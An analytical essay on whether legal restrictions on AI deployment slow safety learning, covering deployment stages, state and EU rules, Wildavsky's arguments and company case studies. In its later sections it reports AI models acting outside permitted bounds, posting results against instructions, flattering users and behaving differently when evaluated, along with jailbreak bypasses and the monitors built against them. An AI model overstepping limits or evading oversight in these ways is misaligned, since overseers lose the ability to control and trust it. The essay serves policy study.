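# Whether restricting AI deployment slows the safety learning that deployment produces

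## What deployment teaches and what a restriction forbids

AI systems fail in ways their developers did not foresee, and many of those failures become known only after people have started to rely on the system. Developers then fix what they can. Some people conclude that AI becomes safe mainly through use, so a law that keeps it out of a role, such as treating patients or driving trucks, may leave it less reliable when it is eventually allowed in. Others answer that developers can learn enough from tests and small supervised trials at much less risk, or that restriction can be right even where it slows the learning.

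Deployment, in this debate, means the use of an AI system on real tasks where its outputs have real consequences. The word is often used more loosely, as in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, where it means making a finished system available, whether to the public or only to the developer's own staff. But people learn nothing from a system's availability unless someone uses it and the result matters. Safety learning is the cycle that can follow, in which people detect a failure, find its cause, fix it and check that the fix holds. A restriction is any rule that keeps an AI system out of a role, limits its use there or requires a human to hold the role.

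Suppose a clinic installs an AI system that sorts patients' messages into urgent and routine. One patient writes to renew a prescription, asks about parking, and adds in the last line that her chest has felt tight since morning. The system marks the message routine, and nobody reads it until the next day. The clinic detects the error when the hospital calls about the patient and a nurse goes back to look for the message. Diagnosing the cause takes longer. The developer pulls other misfiled messages and finds that nearly all of them mention the symptom after a routine request, whereas the training messages, which clinic staff had written as examples, put the symptom first. To fix the problem, the developer retrains the system on messages that mention symptoms late and, in the meantime, routes any mention of chest trouble to a nurse. The developer then checks that the retrained system marks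 new messages of this kind as urgent, and that false alarms haven't increased so much that nurses stop looking at the flag.

The cycle can fail at any step. The hospital may never contact the developer, or the developer may fix how the system handles the words "chest" and "tight" without fixing the underlying cause. Use produces the evidence needed to detect failures, but the remaining steps depend on who holds the records and what they do with them.

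### Degrees of exposure

Engineers can expose a system to the real world gradually, and those in quite different fields describe much the same sequence for doing so. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on systems that learn by trial and error, lists the stages as tests on held-out scenarios, simulation, shadow mode, a small release, and then full deployment.

In a laboratory test, the developer runs the system on fixed cases and counts the errors. Nobody outside the laboratory bears any risk, but the result covers only the cases somebody thought to include. The clinic's system would have passed if staff had also written the test messages. In a simulation, the system's actions have simulated consequences that change what happens next, which engineers call closed-loop testing. This also puts no outsider at risk, but the simulated world contains only what its builders put there.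 *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a robot arm that passes a large simulated test suite and then makes unsafe contact on real hardware, because the simulation idealized how the gripper yields and left out timing irregularities.

Shadow mode, or a silent trial, runs the system on live cases but withholds its outputs. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) proposes this for software that helps write imaging reports, which would process real studies without showing radiologists its work. The developer sees where the system's outputs differ from the ones actually used. For robot upgrades, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) measures the distance between the old and new versions' outputs on the same live input to look for regressions and drift. At the clinic, the system would sort the morning's messages without showing its results, while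 a receptionist sorted them as usual. If the system missed the chest pain buried in a message, the error would show up as a disagreement, provided the receptionist read to the end.

Patients bear no risk from outputs that nobody sees, although the system still handles their private messages. But the trial is open-loop, meaning that the system's outputs don't affect what happens next, so the clinic cannot learn how patients would write if they knew a machine read their messages first. AI agents, which take actions such as sending e-mail or changing files, reach this limit sooner. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes a shadow stage that feeds an agent real inputs and blocks its external writes. Developers can then measure how often real work falls outside what the agent's training covered, but they cannot learn how people would reply to its e-mails, because none are sent.

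In the next stage, a human approves each output before it takes effect. *CAGE-1* (2026), a readiness scale from 0 to 4 for AI agents in companies, places this at Level 2. This already counts as deployment because the outputs have consequences. The developer sees every correction, and a correction is more informative than a silent divergence because the reviewer has looked at the output and rejected it. The weak point is the reviewer's attention. A nurse who has approved four hundred correct sortings may approve the next one without reading it, and the log then shows agreement. Patients bear the risk that both the system and the nurse make a mistake.

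A limited pilot has real consequences but confines them to a few users, places or tasks. If it runs without a reviewer, the developer can see how the system acts alone and how people react to it, but will see few rare cases. A clinic that receives 100 messages a day will see a one-in-100,000 case about once every three years. The pilot's users bear the risk, as do people who share a road or hospital ward with them.

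General use removes the confinement, exposes the rare combinations, and spreads the risk to everyone the system affects. Some AI companies take these last steps deliberately in what they call iterative deployment, releasing systems in stages and using what they learn from each release to make the next one safer. Developers can also reverse these steps. *Governed Capability Evolution* treats an upgrade as provisional even after release and allows developers to remove it, return it to shadow mode or confine it to lower-risk settings.

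### Kinds of restriction

Few laws forbid every stage of this sequence. Most allow the stages up to some point and forbid the rest, so how much learning a restriction prevents depends on where that point falls. All of the rules below generally allow laboratory tests and simulation.

| Restriction | Shadow mode | Human approves each output | Limited pilot | General use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a role | Usually | Only for neighboring tasks | No | No |
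| A human must decide | Yes | Yes | Only with the human deciding | Only with the human deciding |
| Staged permit | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the permitted order | Yes, after the final permit |
| Cap on numbers or places | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the cap | No |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars licensed therapists from letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients, make therapeutic decisions on its own, or detect emotions or mental states. It also bars companies from offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act exempts religious counseling, peer support and self-help materials, but not supervised trials of an AI therapist. AI may still draft a treatment plan for a therapist to review and approve, so even this ban leaves room for some reviewed use. The Act may also rule out shadow mode, in which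 a system produces replies that no client sees. Such a system would not be communicating with anyone, but it could hardly do the job without detecting something about the client's mental state.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, bars health insurers from denying care as medically unnecessary on an AI system's output alone. A licensed clinician or another competent professional must review and approve the denial. Insurers must also keep audit logs and periodically review the system's performance. A rule like this still produces a record of where reviewers disagreed with the AI, which is much of what is needed to detect problems.

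The record is lopsided, however, because the Act lets AI assist with expedited approvals and requires no human check on them. Reviewers see the care that the system marked for refusal but may never see the care it wrongly approved. Iowa has a similar rule. AI may carry out the initial review there but may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading a request, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws*, an industry summary of new rules in seven states. Colorado's Act also stops insurers from paying for psychotherapy that an AI system conducts, which removes one source of funding without banning the use itself.

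A staged permit works differently because it requires companies to gain operating experience before they enter the market. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules under which a manufacturer must test first with a safety driver aboard and then without one before it applies for commercial deployment. Each testing phase must cover 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The department can also limit a fleet's size and where, how fast and in what weather it operates.

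The federal government caps vehicle numbers only for vehicles that don't meet a federal safety standard. *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, from the national road-safety agency, NHTSA, explains how manufacturers can apply for an exemption to build such vehicles. On most grounds, the exemption covers no more than 2,500 vehicles a year over two years. One of the grounds is "field evaluation" of a new safety feature. NHTSA intends to attach operating conditions that it can widen as a driving system develops, which would make the exemption more like a staged permit.

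The European Union's AI Act combines several of these devices. *Article 2* exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, *Article 60* allows real-world testing even outside a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a regulator lets a firm try a product under supervision and relaxed rules. The test may last six months and be extended once for up to six more. An authority must approve it, the people involved must give informed consent except in some law-enforcement cases, and the developer must report serious incidents.

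People must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. This condition protects participants and excludes irreversible decisions from the tests. The Act's outright bans still apply to these tests. Even a silent trial in a working hospital might need approval, since the legal definition depends on where the test happens, not on whether anyone acts on the output.

### The argument in five premises

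The case against restriction rests on these claims:

1. Some failures appear only in real use.
2. When developers find those failures, they fix them.
3. A restriction removes the use in which the failures would have appeared.
4. Nothing that the restriction leaves open supplies the same knowledge.
5. The system will enter the role sooner or later.

If all five hold, the system will be less reliable on the day it enters the role than it would have been without the restriction.

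Premise 1 has good support, though some of the evidence is weaker than it seems. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how systems perform in tests and how they perform in the world. They cite an experiment in which models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Because researchers found this fault by experiment, it shows that the usual tests missed it, but not that only deployment could have exposed it. A medical study they cite comes closer to showing that, since models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. This evaluation awareness may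 change how a model behaves, which is a newer and more troubling reason to accept premise 1.

Skeptics of the companies challenge premise 2. Repairs after release disrupt customers who depend on a system, and Bengio and colleagues judge that current post-deployment measures have limited effect. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers that five AI companies and six American universities published up to March 2025. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes deployment issues such as medical use, persuasion or hallucination. Outsiders also mostly cannot see the companies' logs of real use, and Strauss and colleagues argue that firms have made minimal changes in response to documented harms. Papers are a poor measure of repairs, since a company can fix a fault without publishing anything, and Strauss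 and colleagues note that companies revise models in response to user feedback. But the count does show how little of that work outsiders can check.

People who think sandboxes, shadow mode and limited pilots teach enough deny premise 4. They can often also dispute premise 3, because a rule like Colorado's still allows a good deal of use. But a limited trial supports only conclusions of limited scope. Singh and colleagues propose that a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs, so a flawless daytime pilot supports no claim about driving at night. Their rule doesn't specify where the missing evidence should come from, and a second pilot, at night, might supply it.

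People who would restrict deployment even if doing so slows learning can accept premises 1 to 4. Some reject premise 5 because a society may keep a role human permanently, in which case AI never enters it. Others accept all five premises but reject the inference from "the system will be less reliable later" to "the restriction is a mistake." That inference requires comparing later reliability with the injuries people would suffer in the meantime, and the premises don't include that comparison.

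### Reliability and social effects

Deployment can teach us how wide use of a system affects people and institutions, as well as how reliable the system is, meaning how often it does its task correctly. Suppose the clinic's developer fixes the system so that it never misfiles a message again. After some years, patients have learned that writing "chest pain" gets them a call within the hour, so they write it when they have a sore throat. New nurses have never had to pick out the worried message from a pile of ordinary ones, and cannot do it when the system is down. The error log is empty because the system sorted every message correctly. Bengio and colleagues classify malfunctions separately from systemic risks, such as effects on labor markets and human autonomy.

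Premise 4 is strongest for social effects. Shadow mode cannot reveal them because nobody sees the outputs, and a six-month pilot is too short to change how a profession trains its members. But premise 2 is weakest for these same effects. Retraining a model does not give nurses a skill they never acquired. Wide use would reveal the loss mostly after it had happened, and nursing schools and employers, who may have had no say in the release, would have to repair it.

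## The case that safety is learned in use

The idea that people make a technology safe by using it is older than the debate about AI. Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, gave a classic defense of it in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which covers chemicals, nuclear power, injury law and the human body's defenses. He thought people usually become safer by making mistakes, recovering from them and doing better the next time, though he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. OpenAI later made much the same argument about language models.

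### Trial without error

Wildavsky had sketched the argument nine years earlier, just after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist*, he attacked a rule that he thought opponents of nuclear power were applying, that nobody may try anything without a guarantee against error. He thought the steam engine would never have survived such a rule. The first models of a new technology are rarely reliable, he argued, and engineers improve the second generation by fixing the faults that appear when people use the first. With fewer trials, there are fewer mistakes to learn from, so more errors stay uncorrected.

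The rule also makes safety harder to prove. People anticipate dangers through experience or theory, and a regulator who forbids use until the developer proves it safe leaves only theory. Theory can produce an endless list of possible harms, which the developer must rule out one by one without the evidence that would show which are real. The developer of the clinic's message sorter, for example, would have to guess every way a patient might bury a symptom. The economist Joshua Gans has since built a mathematical model in which some harms are discovered only if people adopt the technology. Wildavsky added that guarding against every conceivable risk costs so much that small firms struggle to compete, which leaves large organizations that tend to respond to surprises late and all in the same way.

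A ban can also preserve dangers that the banned technology would have reduced. Wildavsky's book treats safety and harm as products of the same acts and objects, according to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review essay on Wildavsky and others by the sociologist James Short (1990). Regulators should therefore ask about net benefit instead of demanding no harm. In *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a sympathetic review in Reason, Olson gives the example that people burn more coal and wood if governments block nuclear power. A rule that mandates whatever practice now seems safest has a similar defect, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *Aaron Wildavsky*, because it ends the trials that might have produced something better. A law that reserves a job for humans because they currently do it better would be such a rule.

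Wildavsky distrusted what he called anticipation, in which a central authority predicts dangers and prevents them before they do damage, as when a government forbids the sale of a drug. He called the alternative resilience, the capacity to cope with unforeseen dangers once they have appeared. Wildavsky's chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience* says that resilience is the worse strategy only if people know what the danger is, when it will come, and how and how much to respond, and then act on that knowledge. Where they can predict a danger but don't know what to do about it, or know what to do but can't predict it, he still favored resilience, because acting on a poor forecast may do more harm than good.

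Few of the failures feared from AI meet those conditions, so the argument seems to favor early use. But Wildavsky also assumed that failures would stay small and separate. He held that a system stays stable because its parts take risks and sometimes fail, and Short points out that this works only if one part's failure doesn't bring down its backups. For this reason, Wildavsky's 1979 letter favored a variety of energy sources and said he would limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate. AI has less variety than he wanted for energy. Bengio and colleagues report that a small number of models underpin applications in health care, finance, education and other fields, so one fault can appear in all of them at once. By Wildavsky's own reasoning, that is a reason for limits. He also recommended that people "sample the unknown in small doses," which sounds more like a limited pilot than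 general use.

### Where trial and error works badly

In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) accepted that people need trial and error to make decisions about complex problems, but identified several conditions under which it works badly. A trial may put whole populations at risk, its damage may be irreversible, and there may be too many hazards for anyone to monitor. The evidence may also arrive too late, as with the pesticide DDT, for which persuasive evidence took some 25 years to accumulate. AI roles vary widely in how soon evidence arrives. The clinic learns about a misfiled message within a day or so, but it might take years to notice that its nurses have lost the skill of sorting messages.

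Morone and Woodhouse also asked why the United States had avoided catastrophe from hazards such as toxic chemicals, nuclear power and genetic engineering. They found that regulators had often guarded against the worst outcomes in advance and tested for harm without waiting for it to appear. This suggests that anticipation deserves some of the credit Wildavsky gave to trial and error, though it doesn't refute him, because the country still used these technologies while it learned about them. Short makes a similar point about public health, where governments set up much of the monitoring that revealed hazards.

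Short has two further objections that apply to AI almost unchanged. The first concerns premise 2, that developers fix the failures they find. Wildavsky's strategy assumes that a company's short-term interests favor the kind of trial and error that improves safety, and Short thinks this assumption has seldom held up in empirical studies. Rothenberg (1993), in *Social Strategy and Tactics in the Search for Safety*, is likewise skeptical that less regulation and freer markets would make people safer. The second objection concerns fairness. Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society and paid little attention to who received which. People who may be injured by others' errors are unlikely to be reassured by that total.

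Even in a friendly review of *Searching for Safety*, Katzman (1988) observed that the least acceptable technologies are those that benefit many people and concentrate the harm on a few victims. He was surprised that Wildavsky was so critical of injury lawsuits, since compensation is a way of recovering from error.

Wildavsky replied that inaction also harms people. In his 1979 letter he argued that the relevant question is who will bear which risks, and that expensive alternatives to nuclear energy hurt the poor most. Inaction can likewise harm a patient who has no therapist and is not allowed to use an AI one. This is a good reply to anyone who counts only the new risks, but a weaker one to Short, because the patient whom the early system harms may not be the one who would otherwise have gone without therapy.

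### What GPT-3's users taught OpenAI

OpenAI came to its version of the argument through experience with GPT-3, an early language model. In June 2020, the company began letting outside developers build applications on the model through a programming interface. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that staff had prepared mainly for risks identified in earlier research, such as misleading political content and malicious software. In the two years after access opened, they detected and stopped hundreds of people or groups misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, including producing spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

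As a safeguard, OpenAI limited how much text the model could produce at once, because people running earlier influence campaigns had written long misleading texts by hand. A pilot study of longer outputs showed that the limit had little effect on violations of the company's rules. Staff came to suspect that short posts that amplify misleading content or draw attention to it might be the greater danger.

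Existing benchmarks were also a poor guide to the misuse that OpenAI's staff saw. Some used multiple-choice questions, which don't test what a model writes freely, and some used prompts unlike those of real users. Others left out kinds of output, such as erotic content, that the company had found to accompany misuse. OpenAI built its own measures and classifiers, which are programs that flag prohibited content. It used both to clean up its training data.

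OpenAI concluded that deployment had taught it far more than research alone could have, but its examples support a more modest claim. The lesson about output length came from a pilot. The company also admitted that, because it thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project, it had filtered toxic text out of the training data less aggressively than it might have. It could have discovered this without a public release. The misuse is better evidence, because OpenAI had studied the subject for years with outside experts and still guessed wrong about which kinds would be common. Laboratory tests usually don't include the people who misuse a model, such as sellers of dubious medicines. But OpenAI published no rates of misuse before and after its fixes, so outsiders can see that it detected and addressed failures but can't check whether the fixes held.

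The report also contains a partial answer to Short's doubts about companies. OpenAI developed its InstructGPT models, which it trained to follow a user's intentions, for research on long-term safety, and customers overwhelmingly preferred them to the original GPT-3. A company has good reason to fix a fault that annoys its customers. But OpenAI conceded that its users' interests can differ from society's, and gave the example of fully automated copywriting, which may help its users but pollute the information everyone else reads.

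By 2023, OpenAI had stated the general lesson that there was a limit to what it could learn in a lab, because nobody could predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology. The company had nevertheless spent more than six months studying GPT-4 before releasing it, and said that later systems might need longer. That December, Mądry (2023) credited iterative deployment with much of the company's understanding in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*. These statements are now mainly of historical interest, because they describe models that mostly wrote text for a person to read. An AI agent with access to files or accounts can do damage before anyone has read its output.

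### Learning in a continuous world

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) ties the safety value of deployment to how AI progresses. The company once expected a single leap to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a person. In such a "discontinuous world," developers learn little about AGI from present systems and can only rehearse for it by treating weak models with exaggerated caution. OpenAI now expects a series of increasingly useful systems. In this "continuous world," OpenAI argues, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety," because developers learn how to make the next system safe by watching people use the current one.

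OpenAI qualified this claim by saying that lessons from earlier models are useful for later ones but not definitive, and that some future models may pose unacceptable risks. In that case, it would work to reduce those risks, probably by testing the models in secure settings. It might also restrict them to trusted users, or release only what the AI produces and keep the AI itself in-house. So OpenAI does not think wider release is always the best next step, even in a continuous world.

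The statement's example of misplaced caution was GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019 and at first declined to release in full for fear of misuse. Critics at the time called the fear overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI and first author on its 2022 report, had been closely involved in the release and disputed the company's new account of it (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He said OpenAI released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, so it was already practicing iterative deployment, and none of its caution depended on expecting a sudden leap. He worried that the company was now setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

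GPT-2 could write a few coherent paragraphs before it drifted into nonsense. In hindsight the fears look excessive, but that doesn't show that OpenAI should have known so in advance. The dispute also affects what the argument implies for law. If Brundage is right, OpenAI learned from the model partly by withholding it for several months, and a law that requires companies to release in stages would be compatible with the learning view. The view would then count against only laws that stop a staged release or prolong it for no benefit.

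Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. Some new systems may differ greatly from their predecessors, and experience with the old ones would then be a poor guide. Even a small change can go wrong, as when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it flattered users. OpenAI can reply that the remedy is smaller steps. Opponents of restriction can argue that bans cause the kind of jump Trager warns about. If a state bars AI from a role for five years, the first system it then allows will be very different from anything people have used in that role. The size of the jump depends on how much people learn meanwhile from similar uses that remain legal.

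Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, objected that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful capabilities before developers have fully mitigated them. He called this "reckless experimenting on the public" and said no other industry would be allowed to do it. Other industries do learn from public use to some extent, since some side effects of medicines are discovered only after approval, but patients in the earlier trials consented. OpenAI answers that it tests models both before and after release, and uses several layers of safeguards so that no single failure causes harm. This answer is awkward for the company because its case for learning from deployment depends on how much pre-release tests miss. The more they miss, the more OpenAI can learn from a release, but the more dangerous that release is to the public.

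### The evaluation gap

The most recent support for the view comes from research on those tests. Bengio and colleagues give several explanations for the evaluation gap, some of which offer little support for release. Many benchmarks don't measure what they are supposed to. A multiple-choice format, for instance, may let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut, which inflates its score. Better questions would fix that without any deployment. Bengio and colleagues also mention that rewording a harmful request in the past tense can get around a model's safety training. Test designers hadn't anticipated this failure, but researchers demonstrated it and could have done so before release.

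*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists three other explanations, all related to use: the data a system receives may shift over time, users may change their behavior in response to its outputs, and people may find new uses for it. The paper's example of an unforeseen use is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users provoked into posting offensive messages in 2016. A developer can guess at such changes in advance but cannot observe them, because they are reactions to the system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that AI agents are consistently less reliable on real tasks than their benchmark scores suggest.

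The medical study that Bengio and colleagues cite also supports this view. The researchers examined 300,000 interactions, but they may not have needed that many. If one answer in a hundred was unsafe, a pilot with a few thousand interactions would very probably have revealed the problem. The study is therefore stronger evidence that benchmarks miss failures in use than that only general use can find them.

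Real use could be even more valuable if models can tell when they are being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* reports that some leading models have changed their behavior when they noticed they were being evaluated, and that nobody yet knows how reliably future systems could recognize a well-designed evaluation. But if developers can make tests that a model cannot tell from real work, they won't need to put users at risk to see how it behaves. A silent trial on live cases might already come close to such a test.

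Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma," in which governments that act early may entrench useless or harmful rules, while those that wait for conclusive evidence leave people exposed. They don't recommend a particular policy. Wildavsky showed what is wrong with demanding proof of safety before any use, and demanding proof of harm before any restriction has a corresponding flaw, which is close to what worried Brundage.

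### What the view predicts

If people learn safety mainly through use, general release should reveal serious failures that benchmarks, shadow mode and limited pilots missed. Forecasts offer one way to check. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes that developers state expected rates of misbehavior before a release and then compare them with what users encounter. Accurate forecasts would mean the release had taught developers little about the kinds of misbehavior they had forecast. They would be weaker evidence about the kinds nobody thought to forecast, which Wildavsky cared about most.

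The argument also depends on whether new lessons keep coming as use grows. If the first few thousand cases reveal nearly everything that the next few million would, capping use loses little knowledge. RAND's estimate that driverless cars would need hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate their safety suggests that lessons might keep coming, at least where the worst failures are rare.

If developers learn safety from use, failures that users report should become rarer in later versions, and faster than similar failures that nobody reported. Without that comparison, one could mistake a general improvement in AI for learning from use. The fixes should also last when the developer replaces the underlying model. If old failures keep returning, or each new model brings as many unfamiliar ones as the last, Trager's doubts are justified and AI development is less continuous than OpenAI thinks.

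Finally, a place that bans AI from a role and later lifts the ban should get a less reliable system than it would have had without the ban. This prediction matters most to legislators, but it is also the hardest to test because developers can use what they learn in one place to improve systems in another. A state that bans AI therapists today may later admit systems that developers have improved with patients elsewhere. The loss of reliability should be easiest to see where failures depend on local conditions, such as a region's roads or how its hospitals keep records, and where most large markets have banned AI from the same role at once.

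## The case that limited and supervised use teaches enough

OpenAI learned from a pilot, without a general release, that its limit on the length of GPT-3's outputs did little to stop misuse. Cases like this suggest a middle position, that developers have to put a system to real work to find out how it fails but don't have to give it to everyone. On this view, a restriction that allows small, supervised uses prevents little learning. People who hold it deny premise 4, that nothing the restriction allows supplies the same knowledge.

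The argument that limited use teaches enough depends on how common the failures are. A pilot of a few thousand uses will usually reveal the common ones. General release also reveals failures that are too rare to show up in the pilot and failures that depend on people the pilot left out. Restricting deployment therefore slows learning about serious failures to the extent that they are of these two kinds.

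This argument supports a restriction only if the law still permits some real use, someone keeps and studies records of that use, and there is a way to expand it when the results are good.

### A failure found inside the company

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a case that fits the view well. The company had trained a general-purpose model to work alone for very long periods and had already used it to disprove a well-known conjecture in geometry. Staff then began using the model under monitoring, and it acted outside its permitted bounds in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a technical barrier, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI paused access to the model.

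OpenAI traced the problem partly to its own methods. It had designed its evaluations for shorter tasks, and its safety controls checked one action at a time, so a series of steps that each looked acceptable could lead to a result nobody would have approved. It also found that its models became worse at retaining instructions as a task went on. It trained the model to retain them better, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions in a task and can pause the task and alert the user. It then tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. They caught considerably more of the misbehavior than the earlier ones had, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access for staff, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the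 safeguards.

That is the whole cycle of safety learning, from detection to checking the fix, though the check is the weakest part of the account. OpenAI gave no counts, and a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behavior. The company also graded the severity of the misses itself. One miss it rated low was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it hadn't timed out.

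Both sides can cite this case. OpenAI said the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment," because no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. But no customer had used the model when the staff found the failures, so OpenAI would have learned just as much under a law against public release. A law that also covered a company's use of its own models would have prevented or delayed that learning.

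The case may favor limited use even more than OpenAI's summary suggests. One of the two failures OpenAI described in detail occurred during an internal evaluation, while the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The other also occurred on a task with a scoring system. The length of the tasks and the model's access to real computer systems seem to have exposed the failures. Whether anyone needed the work done may not have mattered. If so, longer and more realistic tests could have found the same faults.

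But the contest also shows a weakness of small trials. OpenAI had told the model to report its result only inside the company, but the contest's own instructions were to post results publicly, and the model did. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. This did no evident harm, since the method was good. Still, OpenAI had limited who could use the model without fully limiting whom its actions could affect. The clinic with the message sorter can contain mistakes more easily, because a misfiled message stays in the clinic. An AI agent connected to the internet can affect people who never agreed to a trial and don't know one is under way.

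### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic had publicly taken a similar path a few months earlier, though at first for a different reason. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In April 2026, *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Anthropic would give the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had tools as good. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It hoped to release models of the same class eventually, but said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

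*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) uses an economic model to argue for trying risky systems on a limited group first, and cites Glasswing as a release designed to produce information about risks. That is only partly right, because Anthropic's stated purpose was to give defenders a head start. Much of what it reported learning in the first weeks concerned other people's software. Anthropic said in a May update to *Project Glasswing* that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and that the hard part was now verifying and repairing them. Maintainers of open-source software had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down.

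Small trials usually miss social effects like this one. About fifty organizations were enough to reveal it because so many others depend on the software those organizations maintain or have examined. A pilot with fifty therapists would not show how the profession copes when every patient has an AI alternative.

But outsiders had trouble checking the lesson. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that the company released too few details and in effect asked people to trust it, and found it odd that developers had patched so few of the flaws. Anthropic said that details of an unpatched flaw help attackers, and that many of the repairs were still within the usual 90-day period. Both points are reasonable, but a limited release leaves fewer people able to test a company's account of its own model. More outside testers could have helped Anthropic's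 staff, too. In the model's system card, a document on its abilities and risks, Anthropic admitted finding oversights late in its evaluations that might have led it to underestimate what the model could do.

To learn about safeguards, Anthropic relied on general use of a weaker model. A week after announcing Glasswing, it released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone, with new filters that blocked dangerous hacking requests. It said that what it learned from the filters' use would help it move toward a broad release of Mythos-class models. This was a clever way to limit exposure, because anyone who got past the filters would reach a less dangerous model. It also supports the view that safety comes from wide use, since the restriction on one model relied partly on the general release of another. When Anthropic announced the later public model, it did not say which improvements came from Opus 4.7's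 users, so it is hard to tell how strongly this example supports that view.

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing. Its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards good enough for a general release. A week later, the company released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic had gone from saying no existing safeguards were sufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months.

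Anthropic said the safeguards were now robust enough. Outsiders it offered rewards had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden uses, and had failed, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress toward one in a brief test. Anthropic also set the filters to block many harmless requests, which a weaker model would answer instead, and kept all traffic for 30 days so that staff could study attacks and false alarms. Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, went only to vetted partners.

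The general release brought two surprises within days, which suggests that limited use had not taught Anthropic enough. Users objected to a safeguard that restricted help with developing advanced language models without notifying the user. Anthropic made the restriction visible and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff." Then, on June 12, the US government imposed export controls on both models after it learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone.

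Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people could use, and that applying this standard across the industry would halt new releases. The company trained a new filter while the controls were in force. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

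These surprises count less against limited use than they seem to. Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, so the bypass revealed little new danger. Amazon's cloud division was also one of the original Glasswing partners, and its researchers could presumably have found the bypass if Anthropic had given them Fable 5 a few weeks before the public. A handful of outside AI developers would probably have objected to the hidden restriction if anyone had told them about it. Anthropic could have learned both lessons from a better-designed pilot. It didn't learn them from the pilot it ran, even though the participants were experts and Anthropic badly wanted to find the faults, which is a reason for some caution about what developers learn from pilots in practice.

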